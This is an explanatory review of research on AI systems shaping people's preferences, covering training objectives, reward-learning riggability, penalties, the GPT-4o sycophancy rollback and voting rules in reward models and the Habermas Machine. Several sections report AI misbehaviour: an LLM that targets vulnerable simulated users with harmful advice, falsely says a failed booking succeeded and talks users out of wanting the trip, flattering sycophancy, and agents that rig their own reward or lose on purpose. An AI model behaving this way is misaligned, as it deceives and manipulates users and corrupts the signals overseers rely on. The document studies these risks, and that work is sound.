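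The myopic objective counts only the next step, so a system using it won't make tonight worse for the sake of later evenings. This protects Ruth only because her first evening of scrolling is worse than a walk. If the influence is pleasant straight away, as with a misleading headline that people enjoy clicking, a myopic system will use it regardless of the disappointment that follows.

The natural shifts objective uses the ratings a person would have held without the system's influence. It allows for people changing by themselves, so it does not hold Ruth to the views she had on one particular day. However, it treats the course she would have taken alone as the right one, and gives a system no credit for helping her to improve on it. It also fails Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. A system that uses that ambition as its standard will still make him a poet.

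The constrained real-time objective rules this out by forbidding any policy that makes the person's ratings develop differently than they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A tutor or therapist could hardly do their job under this rule.

**Ratings that somebody has chosen as correct.** The privileged objective works well if the designer chooses well. One candidate is the fully informed self that some philosophers propose, but they disagree about what such a self would want. Serving the chosen ratings can also move the real person away from them, as happens with Derek's ambition.

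Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable"), allows a policy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one self without making that policy worse for another.

This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But it allows no change in Ruth's case. If the assistant replaces k of her ten walks with scrolling, her original self scores the result at 60 − 2k, so even one replacement lowers the score. In the swapped version, by the same calculation, the assistant may not suggest even one walk. Requiring both selves to approve also ruled out the pianist's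 childhood lessons.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all of a person's possible ratings and exactly how they would change. A real system would have to estimate both. The assumption strengthens their case, because it means that better data would not remove the difficulty. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would. A ninth objective that used more information about how a change came about might do better.

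### When training rewards influence

Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes a person's ratings develop differently from how they would have without the system. This definition includes changes that are side effects and doesn't require the system to plan anything. It can't be used to predict what a particular system will do, since training may never find the best policy.

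A long horizon matters partly because it gives a system time to make up for the low ratings a person gives before their preferences change. Over one evening, scrolling scores 4 and walking scores 6. Over two, scrolling totals 13 and walking 12. If Ruth rated her first evening of scrolling at −54, the totals would be level after 21 evenings and scrolling would be ahead from the 22nd. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two states of mind, no chance events and an irreversible change. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system maximising real-time reward will bring the change about, given a long enough horizon. This holds however strongly the original self objects, because it objects only for a limited time.

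A longer horizon also lets a system use slower kinds of influence, such as building up a habit over several weeks. But a system with a short horizon doesn't account for the later costs of influence. Clickbait raises tonight's clicks and erodes people's trust over the following months, so a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this purpose. Looking further ahead could also make it worthwhile to form addictive habits, a strategy that a short-sighted system would never have discovered. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether real recommenders form such habits in their users.

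It can be hard even to tell how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a video site always shows the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and regularly retrains its prediction model on the latest data. The site chooses only one video at a time, but its predictions reflect everything people watched afterwards, including what the site showed them. Under idealised conditions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance.

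The incentive also depends on who gives the feedback. In the usual form of RLHF, the model generally has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its reply. It can learn tricks that work on labellers in general, such as sounding authoritative, but it can't tailor them to one person. A model trained on feedback from its own users can adapt to what each user has written. Carroll and colleagues suggest that collecting a thumbs-up after every reply and training for the highest total over a conversation would resemble the real-time objective, while using a single thumbs-up at the end would resemble the final one. In 2024 they described both as hypothetical set-ups, not common practice.

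Developers have commercial reasons to use such feedback, because it costs them nothing and tracks whether people come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Users rarely give hearts, but a large service still collects enough to train on. The developers chose hearts partly because they were easy to interpret and correlated with retention and engagement. A heart counts the same whether the user got what they wanted or the chatbot talked them into wanting something else.

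### Models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed what training on approval can do when some users reward bad behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. A copy of the model from before this experiment's training played the users and rated the replies, except in one set of tests where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

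Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated therapy clients to take drugs or steal if the clients rated such support highly. The researchers then made only 2% of the clients gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had the rest give sensible ratings. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable clients from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with people to please them, found no difference between this model and the original.

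Most of this behavior exploits what people already want, but the booking test comes closer to changing it. Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage people from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users who no longer want a ticket have no reason to complain about not getting one. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model discouraged people from booking more often.

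Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. They concede that one of their set-ups, in which users enjoy a harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. In trials with up to ten turns, training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations made the behaviour worse. The 2% result matters most for real products, because it requires only that a few users reward bad advice.

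### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it for sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

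The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

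Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite their doubts because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

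The episode fits the myopic objective better than the long-horizon ones. OpenAI describes training in which the model answers a prompt and receives a rating for that answer. Flattery, like clickbait, is rewarded immediately, so the model could learn it without optimizing for later outcomes. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people tire of. But if flattery gradually makes people less willing to hear criticism, their long-term satisfaction could also rise, and the new measure would reward the change.

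OpenAI's publications show that the company had added users' approval to the training of a widely used product, and that good user ratings helped a harmful update to GPT-4o pass its checks. They don't show that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran extended the dynamic-reward approach to cover both passing and lasting preferences, but they didn't test whether training produces systems that change those preferences. A company could start testing this with its ordinary A/B tests. After a few weeks with the two versions, both groups of users would judge the same set of replies, some flattering and some blunt. If the people who had used the more flattering model now liked flattery more than the others did, the model would have gained some of its approval by changing what users liked.

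## How value learning can account for its own influence

Developers can try to stop a system such as the careers service's AI interviewer from benefiting when it changes what a client wants. But every method requires them to first decide something about the client, such as what she would have wanted without the interview.

### Learning that the system can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer sets the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal to achieve, so a child who adopts it earns 10 points, while a child who aims to be a doctor earns 1. Whether the child can exploit this difference depends on what the parents would say.

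| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | None, because either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal chances, each parent independently | May change the answer, but neither parent is likelier to say "banker" | Unriggable but influenceable |
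| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", as the child knows | Decides the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. It is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function, which is the average over the possible answers. When the parents answer independently, that average is half banker and half doctor, whichever parent the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the table shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

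When the child knows what each parent will say, it asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her lowered its score by one point under either career, because it would still get 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. A careers interviewer with the same freedom would accept a worse interview if that left clients wanting jobs that are easy to find.

An agent whose learning process is unriggable can still reverse its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it earns the point if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it presses the button, the chance that it will earn the point for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the button and loses on purpose.

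Agents may also avoid asking questions. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a case in which both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, it counted half of each reward, so it pursued the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation, but its true score was −0.1. An interviewer trained this way could learn to leave out questions that tend to get answers that lower its score.

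The researchers propose defining the reward function by what would have happened without the agent's influence. In their analogy, an agent told to maximise whatever instructions are in an envelope in an hour's time can write those instructions itself. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own. In the simulation, the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and an agent built on that rule scored 0.9 in the case where the other agent scored −0.1.

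The careers service could similarly define a client's preferences as what she would have told a human adviser who asked a fixed list of questions. The AI could still ask anything, but her answers would count only as evidence of what she would have told the adviser. The service would have to specify that hypothetical conversation exactly in advance, then estimate what she would have said in it. It would also have to restrict later corrections to the learning process, because Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

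An uninfluenceable process needs an answer that the conversation can't change, so it makes the discovery assumption a design requirement. This suits a client who has wanted to be a nurse for years, but it does little for the first-time boot buyer, who hasn't yet formed most of her preferences.

### Penalising changes in preferences

A developer who accepts some influence on users' preferences can try to penalize it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating a recommender's influence before its release. They train a model on records of what a platform showed its users and what the users chose, so that it can infer each user's preferences and predict how these will change. They then run the new recommender on simulated users to see where their preferences end up. Inferring preferences from choices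 requires an assumption about how people choose, and the researchers use essentially the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options.

They also train recommenders on a score with three parts, which they weight equally:

score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by baseline preferences

All three parts rate the items the user picks. The baseline preferences are those the user would have developed with a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. If the system has changed a user's preferences a lot, the items they now pick will score well on the first part and badly on the other two.

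The table shows the results for recommenders that planned ahead, averaged over 1,000 simulated courses of events.

| | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on current preferences alone | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement may not agree to it. They also designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting its users' preferences. The results therefore show that the penalty can work, but not how much real recommenders shift people's preferences.

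A company would have to train and check its recommender on estimated users, since it can't observe anyone's real preferences. When the researchers tried this, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overstated the worst one's combined score, which was 7.17 with the estimated users and 3.36 under the simulated users' actual preferences.

### Removing the incentive

A system trained with a penalty will still change people's preferences if it gains enough by doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that gain. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberate interference can easily harm it.

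A path-specific objective gives an agent credit only for effects that reach its reward without passing through a delicate part of the environment, in this case a person's preferences. To calculate the credit, the designer replaces the delicate part with an estimate of how it would have been after some default action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* suggests a test of whether an incentive remains, and the test fits preferences well. It asks whether the agent's score would depend on its effect on a person's preferences if the agent could choose that effect separately from all its others. Under a path-specific objective, the score would not depend on that choice.

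Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way.

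If the person falls in by accident, however, the path-specific agent takes the short way. The researchers think this adaptability is often what we want, but it is less appealing in the case of Ruth and her phone assistant. The assistant would have no reason to get her hooked on videos. But if a link from a friend did, the assistant could take her new preferences as given and suggest videos from then on.

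The method also doesn't prevent influence that brings the agent no benefit. It is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the change. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

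People's answers to an interviewer seem unstable in much the same way. In the interview experiments, AI systems that were not told to change anyone's mind still changed some answers. A penalty would at least apply to such side effects, so it is the better choice where much of the influence is accidental.

### When the baseline is wrong

Penalties and path-specific objectives both depend on an estimated baseline. Ruth initially rates walks 6 and videos 4, and one evening of videos permanently changes these ratings to 2 and 9. The table gives the three-part score for ten evenings under two baselines.

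| What the designer thinks would have happened without the assistant | Ten walks | Ten evenings of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth would have kept walking | 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 | 85 + 40 + 40 = 165 |
| Ruth would have watched videos on the first evening | 60 + 60 + 24 = 144 | 85 + 40 + 85 = 210 |

If the designer correctly assumes that Ruth would have kept walking, the assistant suggests walks. The other baseline could come from a random recommender that happened to show her videos on the first evening. With that baseline, the term meant to protect her counts in favour of the videos. A path-specific objective would use only the last number in each sum, so it too would favour walks under the first baseline (60 to 40) and videos under the second (85 to 24).

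The result also depends on the weights. If the designer left out the baseline term, videos would win by 125 to 120 even though Ruth's initial preferences still counted. An accurate baseline can still be a bad guide, because if the two activities were swapped, the same calculation would keep Ruth watching videos.

Farquhar and colleagues note that no experiment can establish path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. They suggest estimating the baseline from a trusted policy, from how preferences usually change, or from the person's current preferences, depending on what the designer can simulate or observe.

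### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran make the baseline one setting in a larger framework they call Constructive Alignment. They treat a person's changing preferences as something to regulate, much as an engineer regulates the temperature of a building. Their framework extends the dynamic-reward model by tracking the person's beliefs and all four layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values.

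It also separates the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how the screen presents the options. That helps locate the cause of a shift. If clients of the careers service drift towards office work because the form lists it first, retraining the AI won't help.

The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being while staying within five limits.

| Limit | What it is meant to prevent | What someone would have to measure |
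|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Satisfying passing wants at the expense of lasting commitments | How differently a person would choose if guided by each layer alone |
| Reflective endorsement | Results that the person later rejects | The person's verdict on the whole course of events, at a chosen date |
| Bounded influence | Moving preferences too far or too fast | Preferences with the system and under the baseline, at many points in time |
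| Epistemic integrity | Making the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate | Those beliefs, and the best evidence on each |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off options while the person's wants are unclear | How much control the person still has over their future |

Kanwal and Tran give most of these limits a formula. For bounded influence, let d be the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. At each step, d must stay below a cap, and the sum over all steps must stay within a budget:

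d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ ≤ B

Preferences can't be observed directly, so one of their suggestions is to compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. The careers service could give the same set of choices every month to its clients and to a similar group who had not used the AI. If clients pick office work more often by 3, 5 and 4 percentage points in three successive months, the total is 12, which would exceed a budget of 10.

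This formula adds up the gap at every step, so a change keeps using the budget for as long as it lasts. A client who decides on nursing in the first month and never wavers will eventually exceed any budget. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on speed, but it restricts the size of the gap, so a slow change can exceed it too. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it could register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push a client towards office work or away from it. These faults look fixable, for instance by measuring the change from one month to the next and comparing whole distributions instead of averages.

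The limits can also conflict. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education changed when someone corrected their mistaken beliefs. A system that corrected such beliefs would make them more accurate but use up its influence budget. The designer would have to decide which matters more. Kanwal and Tran also deliberately leave the designer to choose the baseline, the distance measure and all the tolerances.

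Their proposal is more useful as a list of what to monitor than as something a developer could build today. They would sensibly demand more of systems that persist and adapt to one person than of those with brief, minor influence. An agent that books one flight, for example, has little need for a model of its user's identity.

### Standards for the AI's role

A developer could also stop treating the user's preferences as the final test of success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and an assistant should behave as a good assistant does.

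They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or that preferences in one setting carry over to another. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer. It lets people's values grow through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate them. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

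An assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate this from learning how to treat the user. So in Ruth's case, a rule against getting people hooked applies no matter how highly she later rates the videos.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Labellers usually judge which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report which they would enjoy most, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

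One objection is that someone has to elicit the standards too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. People can construct an opinion about a norm as easily as a price for a keyboard, and an AI system that helps to draft the norms could influence them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate the standards. Where there is no agreement, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but that requires predicting answers nobody has given.

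Still, norms seem easier to protect from the system's influence. There are far fewer of them than individual preferences, and people can take months to set them in public before the conversation starts. The careers interviewer might talk a client into wanting an office job, but persuading her can't change a rule that others have already written.

### Checks on the elicitation itself

A service can find out how much influence it has, even without a full theory of what influence is acceptable, by arranging its questions so that the errors show up in the data.

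| Safeguard | Error it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking each person in several ways, such as by choice, price and free text | Answers that depend on the method | A bias that all the methods share |
| Randomising the order and wording of questions | Answers that depend on what came first or on a leading phrase | A topic that no version mentions |
| Giving a random group no AI interview | Changes caused by the AI | Influence from questions that both groups answer |
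| Asking again after a delay | Passing shifts, and answers with no preference behind them | A suggestion that has lasted |
| Reporting a range | False precision | An error common to every estimate in the range |
| Letting people correct the record | Misread answers and omissions | Mistakes that people accept because agreeing is easy |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets that people had labelled for RLHF. Dropping the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The result therefore depends heavily on whose answers the developer keeps, but this doesn't establish that the remaining labellers were right. In the kidney study, people were less consistent when the considerations conflicted, so a developer who simply drops inconsistent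 answers may lose those of people who saw both sides.

Consistent answers can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will easily pass a retest. To detect this misreading, the developer has to ask several questions about the same quality or ask labellers what they took the word to mean.

Many studies lack the comparison group needed to measure an AI's influence. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, every participant talked to an AI about German migration policy and then answered survey questions on the same subject. That order made sense for testing the interview method, but nobody can tell from these data whether the interview changed the survey answers. To measure that effect, the researchers could have had a random half of the participants take the survey first. Another group could have written down their reasons without the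 AI, since explaining an answer can also change it.

Such comparisons need a fair number of people. The immigration interviews shifted answers by about 0.18 standard deviations. A study needs nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small at the usual 5% significance threshold. A large service could manage this by running the full set of checks on a small random share of its users.

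A range is more useful than an average when the methods give different results. Suppose the traveller's past bookings imply that she would pay $12 to avoid an hour's wait. She says $30 when asked directly, and $18 when asked again two weeks later. With a range of $12 to $30, the agent can safely choose the $1,100 ticket with a 3-hour layover over the $900 ticket with a 22-hour one. The extra $200 saves 19 hours, which is about $10.50 an hour and below the whole range. If the range started at $5, the agent would need to ask her.

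Corrections work best if people do more than confirm the AI's summary. The service could ask clients to state their main wish in their own words before it shows them the AI's version, then ask about any difference. The record should also distinguish "no preference" from "never asked". Training shouldn't reward the interviewer when clients leave its summary unchanged, because that would favour summaries that are hard to disagree with.

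### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to make people fit a model, instead of making the model fit people as developers usually do. In their driving game, each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants compare two short stretches of driving. Those who add up the points within each stretch may prefer the one that collects a coin, while those who judge the driver's decisions may prefer the one that heads for the goal, even if it ends before getting there. A learning algorithm has to be built for one way of judging, and it will infer the wrong preferences from people who use the other.

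The researchers tried three ways to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumption. They showed people the relevant total for each stretch, trained them to work it out, or changed only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Displaying the totals and training people both moved answers significantly towards the intended way of judging. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, significant only for immediate outcomes. The effects were hard to control. People trained to judge decisions showed no such shift when they moved to a new game, possibly because they were tired. In a version of the game with random events, one reworded question significantly moved people towards an unintended way of judging. The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the other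 experiments had only nine or ten.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is a reasonable claim in the game, because they taught everyone the points beforehand. It is harder to defend when people are working out what they want as they answer, because training them in how to judge may change what they conclude.

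Such training can reduce error or hide it, depending on what was wrong with the answers. In the driving game, "prefer" is ambiguous, and people can answer more accurately if they know whether to judge outcomes or decisions. But some people would take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40. If a developer trains them to compare average winnings, they will choose the gamble, which is worth $32 on average. A model that assumes people maximise average winnings will then fit their answers very well, even though it is as wrong about their preferences as before. The training has removed the answers that would have revealed the error, and an agent that relies on the model will take risks with their money that they dislike.

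Researchers therefore can't tell from a better fit which has happened, as one of the experiments shows. Training people to add up points made their answers fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those answers worked worse than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness in the model. They could spot the problem only because they knew the true points.

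Developers who don't know the true reward function need another check, such as keeping an untrained comparison group and later asking participants what they think of the agent's decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several sets of answers, each using a different way of judging, because each set can contain information the others lack. For example, judging by outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judging by decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Developers should probably also keep the "can't tell" answers, which the researchers excluded, since some may come from people who have no preference for the training to bring out.

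## How AI systems turn many people's answers into one

Even a council that knew exactly what every resident wanted would need an aggregation rule, a method for combining many people's rankings into one collective decision. Different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Suppose nine residents rank three plans for an empty plot of land.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
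|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with four votes. In an instant runoff, the plan with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes pass to those residents' next choice. Here B drops out, its two votes go to C, and C beats A five to four. The Borda count gives each plan two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. B then wins with 11 points, while A and C get 8 each.

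The residents' preferences were the same in each of these counts. A has the most enthusiastic supporters, most residents would take C over A, and B is the only plan that nobody ranks last. B is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it would beat each of the other plans in a two-way vote, A by five to four and C by six to three. The council could not learn which rule to use by interviewing the residents again, however skilfully.

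### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train one reward model on many people's comparisons also need an aggregation rule, but they rarely choose one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard training method ranks replies by their Borda count.

The example shows why if the three plans are chatbot replies and the nine residents are labellers who compare every pair. B wins 5 of its 9 comparisons with A and 6 of its 9 with C, or 61% overall. A and C each win 44%. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula adjusts the rewards until the predicted number of wins for each reply matches its actual number. B's reward ends up about 0.45 higher than those of A and C, which tie. A reply's total number of wins is its Borda score (5 + 6 = 11 for B), so the rewards follow the Borda order.

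Borda favours widely acceptable options, but it can reject a majority's first choice, and its winner can depend on which other replies are included. A developer might not want either property. Suppose three of five labellers rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A is the first choice of a majority, but B wins by 7 points to 6, with 2 for C. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won by three to two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining a reply's Borda score relative to the replies it is compared with. In practice a language model usually writes those replies, so the kinds of replies it tends to produce affect which one wins.

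People might lie about their preferences to change the result. In the same five-labeller example, if two of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, although C is their last choice, B falls to 5 points, C rises to 4 and A wins with 6. Paid labellers with no stake in the outcome have little reason to lie, but campaigners might do so to make a chatbot favour their side.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly but harms poorer students a lot. This harm doesn't show up in the data because comparisons record which reply people prefer but not how much they prefer it.

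The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of replies is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. Stanford's textbook chapter warns, about a related training method, that oversampling long or controversial replies changes the voting rule, and that a reply's score also depends on which labellers judge which pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit people's choices, for instance because their preferences are circular, the result no longer matches any clean voting rule, and the developer can't say how the system weighed people's answers against each other.

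*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers training formulas that each correspond to a different classical voting rule, so a developer could choose a rule openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a spread of possible scores for each reply, which distinguishes replies that divide people from replies that people are indifferent to.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI system with an explicit voting rule. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups, usually of five, followed a seven-step process to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

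1. Each member privately writes an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and the election until it has four winners.
5. The members rank these four statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
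6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The members never talk to one another. Both kinds of election use the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would pick B for the nine residents. It also prevents identical drafts from splitting the vote.

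To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter than the machine's, but members endorsed the machine's more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. The machine can therefore outperform a motivated amateur, which is useful where nobody can afford a professional.

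In the main experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may like a statement more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine sometimes did not use the criticisms. Members ranked the statements higher when it did.

The treatment of minorities looks good on average. The minority made up 29% of a typical divided group. In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. Opinions still moved somewhat more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

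An average doesn't protect any particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* gives the example of 99 neutral drafts that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, however rarely the model writes such things. The paper proposes giving groups veto power in proportion to their size. If 30% of the members all prefer more than 70% of the possible drafts to some statement, that statement can't win. A minority of that size could then block the insult, because it prefers the other 99 drafts. But this protection depends on what the model tends to write. If most of the drafts were insults, the minority would have too few better ones to block any of them.

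### Agreement found or agreement produced

Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

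The machine may have revealed agreement that people's different wording had hidden, or it may have moved them towards a position they would not otherwise have taken. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their division didn't change, so learning what the others thought was not enough to bring people closer together. The researchers also found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of their statements leaned that way, which counts against crude slanting by the model.

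Neither check distinguishes a good summary from a persuasive one. A fluent paragraph may change people's minds just because they believe it states their group's view. Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect in the rounds where their statements beat the machine's, so the cause may be this form of mediation rather than anything specific to AI.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) calls the result "underdetermined" because it fits both explanations, and proposes a test called the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, each person rates 20 to 40 considerations, such as arguments and values, and ranks a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the difference between the two correlations.

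index = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.7 but their rankings of the policies correlate at only 0.2, the gap is 0.5. They see the issue in much the same way but want different policies. If a group's average gap fell from 0.3 to 0.25, its score on the index would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, which is about the average rise in the twelve citizens' assemblies Flechtner uses for comparison. People can disagree and still score well, as long as they disagree about policy about as much as they disagree about the considerations.

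The index would detect a group whose members had accepted a conclusion without their reasons aligning. But if a draft supplied both the conclusion and the reasons, members who adopted both would also score well, so the index would miss the draft's influence. Flechtner's new evidence comes from discussions among AI agents, so it can't show how the Habermas Machine's human users reasoned.

A better control would vary the draft. The machine could write two statements that it predicts a group will like equally, one stressing young people's stake in the future and the other their inexperience, and show each group one of them at random. Both sets of groups should end up with about the same views if the agreement already existed, but each should move towards the draft it read if the statement produced the agreement. A further set of groups could read the same statements labelled as an outsider's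 work, to measure how much the words "your group" contribute. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the agreement lasted.

AI can also help with a political conversation without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online chat an assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions stayed the same.

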